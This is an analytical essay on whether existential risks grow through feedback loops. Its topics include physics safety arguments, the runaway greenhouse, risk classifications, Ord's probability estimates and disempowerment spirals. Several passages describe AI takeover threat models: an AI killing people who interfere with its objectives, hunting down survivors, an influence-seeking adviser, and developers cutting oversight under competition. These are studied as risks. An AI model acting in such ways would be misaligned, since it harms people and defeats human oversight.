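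The assumed chance of one in a thousand is at the low end of an estimate cited by Ord and colleagues, that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that the leading ones do. The strangelet study took about 30 steps to reach its bound of 2 in a billion. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist spoke of even smaller collider risks, below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far less than the chance of a mistake in any human argument.

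Correcting an error could raise an estimate of one in a billion a great deal, but could lower it by at most one in a billion. The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for illustration, and a physicist who thinks strangelets almost certainly don't exist could reasonably choose a far smaller number. The formula shows that a tiny calculated risk proves little, but it gives no independent reason to think that colliders are dangerous.

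Additional safety arguments help if they don't share the same weaknesses. The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create microscopic black holes. A 2008 study argued that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, so that those made by cosmic rays would have been caught inside the Earth or other bodies. And if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. How much weight to give such a remote possibility depends on views about precaution as well as on physics. Ord and colleagues praised the approach but still thought the safety report should not be the last word, because everyone alive was at stake.

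### The runaway greenhouse

In a different kind of runaway, a planet warms until its oceans evaporate. This probably happened to Venus long ago. Earth's net feedback is negative today because a warmer surface sends more heat to space, an effect climate scientists call the Planck response. In *The Planck response and the stabilization of the global surface temperature*, Marotzke explains that thawing permafrost, for example, adds to warming but cannot cause a runaway, because its effect is much weaker than the Planck response.

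Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, describe how the Planck response can fail. Heat escapes to space mainly from high in the atmosphere, above most of the water vapour. In a very hot, steamy atmosphere, the temperature at that height depends only on the properties of water. Further warming at the surface adds more vapour underneath but doesn't change the emitting layer, so the heat escaping to space levels off at about 300 watts per square metre. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than that, it keeps warming until the surface reaches about 1,100°C and glows at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

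Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Adding carbon dioxide warms the surface, but once the climate settles, the planet still emits only as much energy as it absorbs, so carbon dioxide doesn't by itself raise the outgoing heat to the runaway greenhouse limit. Absorbing more sunlight would, but Goldblatt and Watson calculate that Earth would have to absorb an extra 45 watts per square metre to reach even a low estimate of the limit, 285. Turning all land into dark ocean would add 5, and removing every low cloud would add 25.

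The limit is uncertain. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites values of 293 and 276 from more recent models. Clouds may also offer less protection than researchers once hoped. In the three-dimensional model of *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), clouds amplify the warming, but a runaway still requires about 10% more sunlight than Earth receives today, because dry regions of air let heat escape. At its current rate of brightening, the Sun will reach that level in about a billion years.

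Researchers have disagreed more about whether carbon dioxide could trigger a runaway greenhouse. Goldblatt later calculated that it could, using updated data on how water vapour absorbs radiation. Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* puts the threshold at 30,000 parts per million, about ten times what most experts think burning all available fossil fuels could release. Ramirez, Kopparapu and colleagues (2014), in *Can increased atmospheric CO₂ levels trigger a runaway greenhouse?*, used similar data and concluded that it probably could not. However, on the most alarming assumptions they could make, their model came close to a runaway at about 12 times the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide, and they estimate that fossil fuels could produce a tenfold rise at most. Because the gap between 10 and 12 is small, their conclusion is reassuring only if those assumptions are unrealistic.

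The best-known warning came from the climate scientist James Hansen, who wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands and tar shale, would make the fate of Venus "a dead certainty". In *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), Hansen and his co-authors concluded that no plausible human emissions could cause a runaway in the strict sense. In *Runaway Climate* (2026), Hansen now reserves "runaway climate" for passing a point of no return, after which devastating consequences are unavoidable. *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a runaway is still possible if warming releases carbon from natural stores. However, carbon from those stores faces the same obstacle as carbon from power stations.

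Climate change is still dangerous. A stable "moist greenhouse", far hotter than today, remains physically possible, though reaching it with carbon dioxide alone would take more than 10,000 parts per million. Much smaller changes would also be disastrous. The Eos article *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* describes a 2026 paper on how melting ice, thawing permafrost and other tipping points could commit the planet to about 5°C of lasting warming. Ramirez and colleagues expect that a tenfold rise in carbon dioxide could make much of the Earth uninhabitable for people.

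### Where there is no such physics

In these cases, a feedback loop that sounded plausible turned out to be below its threshold, or very probably so. This doesn't show that warnings about runaway processes are usually false alarms. The physicists who ruled out a burning atmosphere also correctly predicted that a large enough mass of plutonium would explode in a chain reaction. Their methods were useful because they could be used to predict a runaway process as well as to rule one out.

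Those methods depended on conditions that are often missing. Nitrogen nuclei behave the same way every time, so a measurement made at Oak Ridge in the 1950s still holds, but a virus can mutate, and a reproduction number measured last month may no longer apply. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could also set a ceiling on the danger by assuming that every close encounter led to fusion. There is no comparable ceiling on how fast depositors can panic, or on how much an AI system might speed up the research that improves it. The strength of that feedback loop depends on computing power, data, methods and people's decisions, all of which change as the process goes on.

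The argument from cosmic rays applies even more narrowly, because it works only for events that have already happened many times in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not cover dangers that new technology creates, such as engineered microbes. The argument also does not cover AI systems that do AI research, since they have no long natural track record.

A process may be below its runaway threshold even if no one has proved it safe. Without a proof, anyone who claims it is below needs other evidence, such as measurements of the feedback loop while it is still weak, and has to keep checking because the process could later cross the threshold.

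## Do existential risks usually grow this way?

Most harmful events begin small, as when a new virus infects one person or a fire starts in one building. To threaten all of humanity, they have to grow enormously while people are trying to stop them. An outbreak that has killed 100 people would have to become 8 million times larger to kill 800 million, about a tenth of everyone alive. Growth that feeds on itself can do this in 23 doublings. Without such growth, something would have to cause 8 million separate disasters of the original size.

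Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that people usually expand activities that help them and discourage those that hurt them. A process that harms large numbers must therefore either need little help from people or get around their caution. Once the harm is obvious, people may also cooperate against it, so a global disaster has to hamper their response or have too much momentum for them to stop. An epidemic fits this description well because it spreads without anybody wanting it to and gains momentum as it grows.

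On this argument, self-propagation is a likely route to global disaster, but there are others. A disaster can be global from the start, or a small event can set off something people have already built, such as a nuclear arsenal. Self-propagating harm also tends to grow in stages, which gives people more chances to stop it. Self-propagating disasters may therefore make up a larger share of the disasters that start than of those that reach everyone.

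### Large, leverage and cascading risks

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by how they become global. A risk is *large* if the damage is already global when people could first respond to it. If the damage is still small at that point, the risk is a *leverage* risk if it becomes global in one or a few very large steps, and a *cascading* risk if it does so in many moderate ones. Three steps that each multiply the death toll by 200 would take a disaster from 100 deaths to 800 million. Twenty-three doublings would lead to about the same number but leave far more opportunities to intervene.

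An asteroid is a large risk even if astronomers see it coming years ahead, because no small-scale damage comes before the impact. The warning gives people time to deflect the asteroid or store food, but the disaster has no local stage at which they could contain it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the scheme to five scenarios. They class the release of an engineered virus by terrorists as a cascading risk, and an asteroid strike that blocks out the Sun as a large risk. Two scenarios concern nuclear war. In one, a false alarm leads to a launch and then a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet. In the other, a proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers. Both are leverage risks, because a few people can set off extremely powerful weapons. In the last scenario, an AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its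 objectives. They class this as a leverage risk too, on the assumption that a single improvement in an algorithm triggers it, but add that it could instead cascade rapidly.

Only one of the five scenarios is cascading, or two if the AI scenario is as well. This is weak evidence against the claim that existential risks typically run away, because the five scenarios are illustrations rather than a representative sample. The paper includes two versions of nuclear war and one pandemic. If it had also included a natural pandemic, two of six scenarios would be cascading, even though the dangers people face would be the same.

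The scheme also measures the size of the steps, not whether each step causes the next. Asbestos use spread widely before people realised that it caused disease, but the disease did not lead anyone to install more asbestos. Conversely, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the loss of one key species, which might make a whole ecosystem collapse, as an example of leverage in nature. Yet the collapse could well involve feedback, as each further extinction removes food or shelter that other species need. A count of cascading risks is therefore only a rough guide to how many risks are self-reinforcing.

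### How a threat spreads around the world

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) get closer to the question of feedback by distinguishing three kinds of mechanism that carry a threat around the world. Replicators, such as viruses, computer worms and some ideas, make copies of themselves. Natural global-scale mechanisms include winds, ocean currents and asteroids big enough to affect the whole planet directly. Human-made networks include air travel and the internet.

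Of these, only replicators are self-reinforcing by nature. Wind can spread dust over a continent, but the dust doesn't produce more dust. A network can carry a replicator or something that makes no copies. An attacker can shut down power stations over the internet without a replicator, but a worm that copies itself from one station to the next would make the same attack faster and wider.

The mechanisms often work together. A modern pandemic combines a replicating pathogen with air travel, and a virus that infected many species of fish could spread on ocean currents. This is partly why an old kind of hazard can become more dangerous even if the pathogen hasn't changed. Air travel lets an outbreak start growing in many cities at once, so people have less time to respond before it is global.

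Avin and colleagues apply their scheme to eight hypothetical scenarios. Two of them, a natural pandemic and an engineered pathogen, clearly depend on a replicator. Three others (an asteroid strike, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war) could all cause mass starvation by reducing the sunlight that reaches crops. Ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of the three, whether or not the original disaster fed on itself.

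### Eight scenarios

Nearly every violent event contains a feedback loop. A nuclear warhead works by a runaway chain reaction, which ends in about a millionth of a second when the warhead blows itself apart. A volcanic eruption can also drive itself, because escaping magma lowers the pressure underground, which lets gas bubble out and push up more magma. If loops like these counted, almost every hazard would be self-reinforcing and the label would mean little. The table therefore classifies hazards by whether the growth of the *danger to people* feeds on itself, since this determines whether a delay makes the problem harder to stop.

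| Scenario | What grows | Does the growth feed on itself? | Where it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | The cloud of dust from one impact | No | When the dust settles and crops grow again |
| Supervolcano | The cloud of ash and sulphur droplets | No | When the eruption ends and the droplets fall out of the air |
| Natural pandemic | The number of infected people | Yes, while R is above 1 | When immunity, distancing or vaccines push R below 1 |
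| Engineered pandemic | The number of infected people | Yes, while R is above 1 | At the same limits, unless its makers have weakened them |
| Mirror-image bacteria | The number of bacteria, in living things and the environment | Yes | Unknown; perhaps where usable nutrients run out |
| Nuclear war | The number of warheads used, then smoke and famine | Partly; strikes provoke more strikes, but the smoke does not | When leaders stop, or when no usable warheads are left |
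| Climate change | The temperature | Partly; warming causes more warming, but less each time | At a higher stable temperature, some time after emissions end |
| AI takeover | AI systems' abilities, numbers or share of control | Depends on the scenario | Unknown; perhaps at limits of hardware, energy or human resistance |

Nobody has yet made mirror-image bacteria, which would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some biologists fear that immune systems and natural predators would not recognise them. If so, they could multiply with much weaker limits than ordinary microbes face. How well they would grow outside a laboratory is uncertain.

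Three of the eight scenarios are clearly self-reinforcing and two clearly are not. Nuclear war, climate change and AI takeover are harder to place.

Cascading risks usually spread without anyone deciding to spread them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name escalating conflict as the major exception. A nuclear strike leads to another only if a leader orders it, so two governments could in principle end the exchange at any moment, which nobody can do with a virus. If they don't, the number of weapons limits the destruction. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), a talk updating his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord said there was no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would lead to human extinction. But he also thought arsenals would probably grow, since the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026. An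 arms race is itself a feedback loop, and it raises the limit on how destructive a later war could be.

Scientists can estimate the strength of the feedback loops in climate change. Ord notes that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, now estimates that the likely warming with feedbacks is 2.5 to 4°C. The loops double or triple the warming, so the feedback fraction f is about 0.5 to 0.7, below the runaway threshold of 1.

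AI takeover is the hardest to place because the phrase covers several different processes. If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, their growth in ability could reinforce itself. A single discovery could instead make one system far more capable almost at once, which would be leverage. In *The Precipice*, Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse of very powerful AI systems and a gradual handover of power from people to AI. A gradual handover might reinforce itself, if people who rely on AI lose the skills to do without it, or it might be the sum of many separate decisions.

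Three to five of the eight scenarios are self-reinforcing, depending on whether nuclear war and AI count, or six if climate change does too. The total also depends on who draws up the list, since someone who treated the three biological scenarios as one would have six entries, only one of them clearly self-reinforcing.

### Weighting the scenarios by probability

Counting scenarios gives an asteroid strike as much weight as an engineered pandemic, although few researchers think them equally likely to destroy humanity. Weighting each scenario by its probability avoids this problem but requires probabilities, and nobody can measure how often existential catastrophes happen.

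The most widely used estimates are Ord's from 2020, which give the chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause over the following hundred years. Aird (2020) reproduces them in a database alongside other estimates. Ord put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroids or comets at 1 in a million. He gave no separate estimate for mirror-image bacteria.

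On these figures, the seven scenarios together carry a risk of about 13.6%. Pandemics account for a quarter of that risk, AI for nearly three quarters, and the other five scenarios for less than 2%. So about 25% or about 98% of the risk is self-reinforcing, depending almost entirely on whether one counts AI as self-reinforcing.

Ord also assigned 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-caused risks and 1 in 50 to "other" human-caused risks. Including them, along with 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage other than climate change, widens the range to between 18% and 98%, because nobody can say how an unforeseen risk would grow. His estimates add up to about 19%, more than his stated total of 1 in 6. Most of the difference is probably rounding, and some arises because humanity can lose its future only once. If the risks were independent, the combined figure would be just under 18%.

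These numbers are Ord's personal judgements. For AI, he combined a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century with a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. For nuclear war, he combined a 5% chance of full-scale war with a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Neither calculation includes a growth rate or a feedback loop, so the estimates are not evidence about how each danger would grow.

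Ord warned that his figures give only the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Even that margin changes the answer. If the true risk from engineered pandemics is three times Ord's figure and the risk from AI is a third of his figure, pandemics account for 74% of the total, but if the errors are reversed, they account for 4%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird finds a factor of three surprisingly precise for such an uncertain subject. Aird also can't tell which kinds of AI catastrophe Ord's figure of 1 in 10 covers, so the figure may combine several kinds that would grow in different ways.

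Other people's estimates differ by much more than a factor of three. Aird's database includes estimates for AI of 0.05% from James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, and 50% from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Fodor's figure covers only one route to catastrophe, and he asks readers not to take it very seriously. When guesses are very uncertain, the risk ranked highest in a list is also more likely than the others to be overestimated, because a large upward error is one way to reach the top.

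Ord returned to the estimates in the 2024 talk but gave no new numbers because, he said, none had moved far. He said the risk from climate change had fallen, since emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for warming, previously 1.5 to 4.5°C. The nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. Since nuclear war and climate change contribute so little to the total risk, these revisions barely affect the share that is self-reinforcing.

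A 2022 forecasting tournament weighted the risks differently. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports forecasts by 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war. A separate survey after the tournament put the risk from all pathogens at about 0.012%. For catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first at 4%, ahead of AI at 2.13% and pathogens at 1.8%.

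The next table gives the self-reinforcing share of total risk under each set of weights. Each column treats a different group of risks as self-reinforcing. Ord's total covers the seven scenarios, and the superforecasters' totals cover pathogens, AI, nuclear war and natural hazards other than disease.

| Estimates used as weights | Pandemics only | Pandemics and AI | Pandemics, AI and nuclear war |
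|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 25% | 98% | 99% |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 3% | 83% | 99% |
| Superforecasters: over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 23% | 49% | 99% |

The claim that existential risks are usually self-reinforcing therefore depends mostly on AI. Self-reinforcing risks are a minority in every row if AI is left out. Including AI makes them most of the estimated risk of extinction and existential catastrophe, but only about half of the risk of losing a tenth of humanity. The tournament's AI figures are also old, because forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The AI experts who took part were already more worried than the superforecasters and put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%.

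The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful. If so, nobody can say what share of existential risk is self-reinforcing, and the only way to make progress is to study the mechanism of each danger separately.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

By either way of counting, self-reinforcement is common among the risks that people create, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for extinction. Examples include engineered pathogens and mirror-image bacteria. Ord's "other" category includes nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets and extreme scientific experiments, and in the worst versions of all three, something spreads or copies itself without further human help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect automation to create more opportunities for cascades, as larger systems run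 without people involved.

Self-reinforcing harm is less common among natural hazards. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars do their damage without it. Pandemics are the main exception, but Ord doesn't class them as purely natural, because modern travel and medicine have changed how diseases start and spread.

Existential risks don't have to be self-reinforcing. A large enough asteroid could cause extinction through a single impact and the dark years after it. An AI catastrophe may not require self-reinforcement either. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that humans could gradually and permanently lose power as institutions delegate more decisions to AI and become dependent on it. This would count as an existential catastrophe only if people had no realistic way to take that authority back. It could happen without AI progress ever accelerating.

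COVID-19 shows that self-reinforcing spread isn't enough to create an existential risk. The virus reached almost every country, and Ord estimates that it killed more than 25 million people, or about 0.3% of humanity, but he does not consider the pandemic an existential risk. A pathogen also has more trouble reaching the last survivors than the first billion victims, because infections slow down as people become scarcer and travel less. Some isolated peoples and submarine crews may never be exposed.

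Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe other ways a disaster could overcome this last obstacle. It could be everywhere at once, like a poison throughout the atmosphere, or it could ruin the environment that survivors need. A person or machine could also deliberately hunt survivors down. An AI system might be able to do this, but some forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that it would, because millions of people live in very remote places and killing them would take a lot of effort for little benefit. Their objection applies to extinction, but an AI system that took permanent control of humanity's future would cause an existential catastrophe even if it left people in remote places alone.

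## Harms that disable the response to them

### Three layers of defence

A disaster can wipe out humanity only if people fail to prevent it, fail to stop it from becoming global, and then fail to survive it or recover. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give each failure a probability. For a given risk, c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

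p = c × g × e.

If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, then their product, p, is 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of the three factors halves p to 1 in 2,000. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects, since taking four points off e reduces p by 80%, while taking four points off g reduces it by 20%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to work out which factor they can halve the most times with their budget. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and almost impossible to lower, so the money should go towards reducing c and e.

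This advice assumes that lowering one factor leaves the others alone, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they set aside interactions between the layers. Suppose that 10 of 100 global catastrophes would cause extinction. A better response system stops 50 of the 100 before they become global, but none of those 50 would have caused extinction. That halves g but doubles e from 10% to 20%, so p doesn't change.

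Other interactions weaken several layers at once. If a regional war raised the probability of each of the three failures by half, p would be 3.4 times as high, even if the war itself threatened nobody outside the region. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller example, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to this one, and the resulting congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

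The formula treats the risk as multiplicative, which is no longer accurate if the harm damages the defences against it.

### Disempowerment spirals

A threat can weaken the response capacity that would have contained it, which lets the threat grow and weaken that capacity further. *Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) introduces this loop with the example of a criminal gang taking over a city. The gang frightens witnesses and bribes police officers, so fewer of its members go to prison. It can then frighten and bribe more people, and its reputation discourages others from opposing it.

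Response capacity can be divided into reasoning, implementation and coordination. Reasoning capacity is the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do, which a government loses if infiltrators tamper with its intelligence reports. Implementation capacity is the ability to carry out the plan, which a country at war loses when bombing destroys its factories. Coordination capacity is the ability to act together. In a polarised country, people may recognise a danger and know the remedy but not trust each other enough to apply it.

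A harm that disables the response to it usually weakens the response to other threats too. HIV attacks the immune system, and many of its victims die of other infections that a healthy person would survive. A society that has lost trust or industrial capacity is similarly exposed to dangers unrelated to the original threat.

A spiral also has a critical threshold, after which the victim can no longer regain control without outside help. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt stress that this point typically comes well before the end. A business may be beyond saving once enough of its best employees have left, even if it keeps trading for years. A pandemic could have several such points: when nobody can stop it spreading through the population, when key institutions are lost, and finally when nobody survives. They conclude that people who study existential risk should pay less attention to the final disaster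 and more to the period when action still works.

Their boldest suggestion is that most existential risk has something of this character. They reason that dangers from outside, such as asteroids, are small over the next century compared with dangers that people create. People now have a good deal of control over their surroundings, and they would presumably lose it in the course of things going very wrong. It is easier to imagine them losing it step by step than all at once. They say they "don't have a tight argument" for this.

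The main distinction is between losing control and losing it through a self-reinforcing loop. An existential catastrophe by definition leaves people unable to recover, but that loss of capacity may be a result of the disaster rather than a cause. A surprise nuclear attack could destroy a country's government in an hour, but it would succeed because the missiles were fast, before any weakening of the government affected the outcome.

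Douglas and Cotton-Barratt think the best objection to their view is that humanity may never have had enough capacity to respond, because it can't foresee the largest dangers or cooperate against them. They reply that there would still probably be an early stage at which people had the problem under control. If such a stage is enough to make a disaster a disempowerment spiral, nearly all man-made disasters would qualify.

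### A threat that shrinks before it wins

A small model shows why the threshold can be hard to notice. (The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.) Let T be the size of a threat and R the response capacity. At each step, both change according to their old values:

new T = 1.2T − 0.2R

new R = R − 0.1T

Without a response, the threat (T) grows by 20% each step. The response (R) reduces the threat but is weakened by it. If R stayed at 1, the threat at the next step would be 1.2T − 0.2. That is less than T whenever T is below 1, so society could contain any threat below that level.

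Erosion lowers that limit. To find the new one, look for a ratio k = T/R that stays the same from one step to the next:

(1.2k − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1k) = k

This simplifies to k² + 2k − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Below that ratio, the threat falls faster than the response and eventually disappears, while above it the response falls faster and the threat eventually escapes. If R starts at 1, society can therefore contain a threat of 0.7 but not one of 0.8.

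| Step | Threat | Response capacity | Largest threat it can still contain | Cut in the threat needed to regain control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 60% |
| 12 | 1.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 97% |

When the threat starts at 0.8, it shrinks for five steps in a row, but response capacity falls by more than a third over the same period. An official who tracked only the threat's size would report steady progress and might well move staff to other work at step 5. By then, regaining control takes a 33% cut, whereas 8% would have been enough at the start. Response capacity reaches zero by step 13.

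Even a threat that society contains can weaken its response to the next one. A threat that starts at 0.7 is gone by step 11, but it leaves response capacity at 0.56. The model doesn't include any recovery of capacity, so the largest threat that society can then contain is 0.41. A second threat of 0.5, which society could easily have contained at the outset, would overwhelm the response.

### Epidemics that outgrow or consume the response

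Epidemiologists have built more realistic models of the same problem. *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) simulates COVID-19 in a country of 80 million people, using Germany as the example. In the model, health workers test people with symptoms, trace the contacts of those who test positive and ask them to isolate. The simulation then adds 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within a week, to represent holidaymakers coming home. If tracers can handle 718 new cases a day, the outbreak stabilises again. If they can handle only 470, the same arrivals set off an epidemic that speeds up as soon as cases exceed that limit.

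Smaller shocks can add up to the same result. With the higher capacity, the system can handle a single wave of 3,331 infections. If waves of that size arrive every three months, the system fails after the third. If they arrive every six weeks, it fails after the second, because cases are still high from the first. Failure can also come late. In another run, Contreras and colleagues slightly increased contact between people, and cases rose slowly at first and steeply only after about day 100, when the tracers could no longer keep up.

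*Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing* finds a similarly abrupt failure. Testing and tracing suppress an outbreak in which each case would otherwise cause 2.3 more. If each case would otherwise cause 2.7 more, the outbreak looks almost the same at first, but it grows slowly until it reaches the limit on tests and containment fails. About half of people are then eventually infected, compared with nearly zero when containment holds.

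In these simulations, the tracers still handle as many cases as before, but the virus spreads beyond their capacity. A disempowerment spiral requires the capacity itself to fall. *Disease-induced resource constraints can trigger explosive epidemics* (Böttcher, Woolley-Meza and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of that case, in which healthy people pay for the treatment of the sick. Each new infection therefore adds a patient to treat and leaves one fewer person paying.

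In the simplest version, nobody recovers without treatment, and recovery gives no immunity. Let q be the share of patients who recover each day while there is money, and c* the highest affordable cost of treating one patient. If the disease's reproduction number is τ, infections level off when a share 1/τ of people are healthy and the rest are sick. The budget balances if what the healthy produce covers the cost of the day's recoveries, which gives

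c* = 1/(q(τ − 1)).

With a tenth of patients recovering each day and τ = 2, a course of treatment can cost up to ten days of one healthy person's contribution. At τ = 3, the limit is five days. Above the limit, the money runs out, recoveries slow, the number of contributors falls further, and eventually everyone is infected. This can happen even when τ is below 1 if enough people are sick at the start.

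Böttcher and colleagues got similar behaviour when they simulated the disease on a real friendship network of 2,539 American school students. Their model shows that a spiral can turn a manageable disease into an uncontrollable one. It doesn't show how often that happens, and it assumes that no help arrives from outside.

### How AI could weaken society's response

In most accounts of an AI catastrophe, a powerful system seizes control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" route and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

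Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. Criminals routinely break into networked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments can't organise a joint response because each has a crisis at home and their citizens no longer believe them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

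Harms can build up without always reinforcing one another. Ten unrelated harms could each remove a little resilience, with feedback beginning only when that resilience gives out. Kasirzadeh describes some loops in the build-up, for example when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance, but leaves modelling these loops and checking the models against history to later research. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected. That makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that survivors could never rebuild.

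Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks more closely at how one harm could hinder the response to another. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales describes four ways in which AI could bring one about:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Frequent cyberattacks or biological attacks could exhaust the people and institutions that deal with them, much as COVID-19 at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity.
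- Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in repairing it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

These interactions form a loop only if the damage eventually worsens whatever caused it. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, people lose their jobs as a result, and the unemployed become alienated and easier to deceive. Bales suggests three ways a polycrisis can become an existential catastrophe: a few people gain extreme power, institutions hand most decisions to AI, or AI systems take over a society already too weak to stop them. Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on scenarios that go badly.

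*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the damage requires no crisis. Governments and companies serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Workers' pay equals about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people lose the influence that came with being needed. They may still vote, and may even be rich, but have less and less effect on what happens.

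People could notice this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each institution they might use to correct the others is under the same pressure. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but it would then depend on the companies for its revenue, and citizens would depend on the government for their living. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax, and if they won, they would have more money for lobbying.

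As a partial precedent, the paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its government, though, and the paper's concern is a state that would not. A long decline in the share of income that goes to workers would be an early sign of the process, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, that share has been stable in the United States for more than a century.

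A similar loop could operate within one person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who follows an AI adviser with a certain probability and otherwise acts as they would have anyway. Following advice makes the person more likely to follow it next time, and reliance fades with disuse. An adviser that seeks influence can therefore use some of its influence to gain more. The model is intentionally crude and leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own. For example, a driver told to take a side street might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a different detour.

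### Competition between developers

AI developers could restrain themselves by testing a system for longer or keeping people in charge of important decisions, but competition discourages this. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and that states face the same pressure from rival states. Each company that relaxes its oversight then increases the pressure on those that have not.

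Whether this loop runs away depends on how strongly each developer reacts to the other's cuts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers each test new models for ten weeks, and one cuts a week to get ahead. If each responds to any cut by the other with a cut half as large, the first ends up cutting about 1.3 weeks and the second 0.7. If each responds with a cut 90% as large, they cut 5.3 and 4.7 weeks, so one developer's one-week cut roughly halves testing at both. If each matches the other's cuts in full, they keep cutting until no testing is left or something else stops them.

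The law, the fear of lawsuits or customers who want reliable products could limit this competition. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI companies have a financial reason to oppose some kinds of regulation. If the companies succeed, competition removes a limit on itself and becomes a disempowerment spiral. The paper cites as a precedent the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. Many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the industry's influence greatly delayed the response but did not disable it.

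This argument about incentives doesn't establish how strongly AI developers react to each other. A developer that thinks an accident would bring strict regulation on the whole industry also has a selfish reason to be careful.

### When threats strengthen the response

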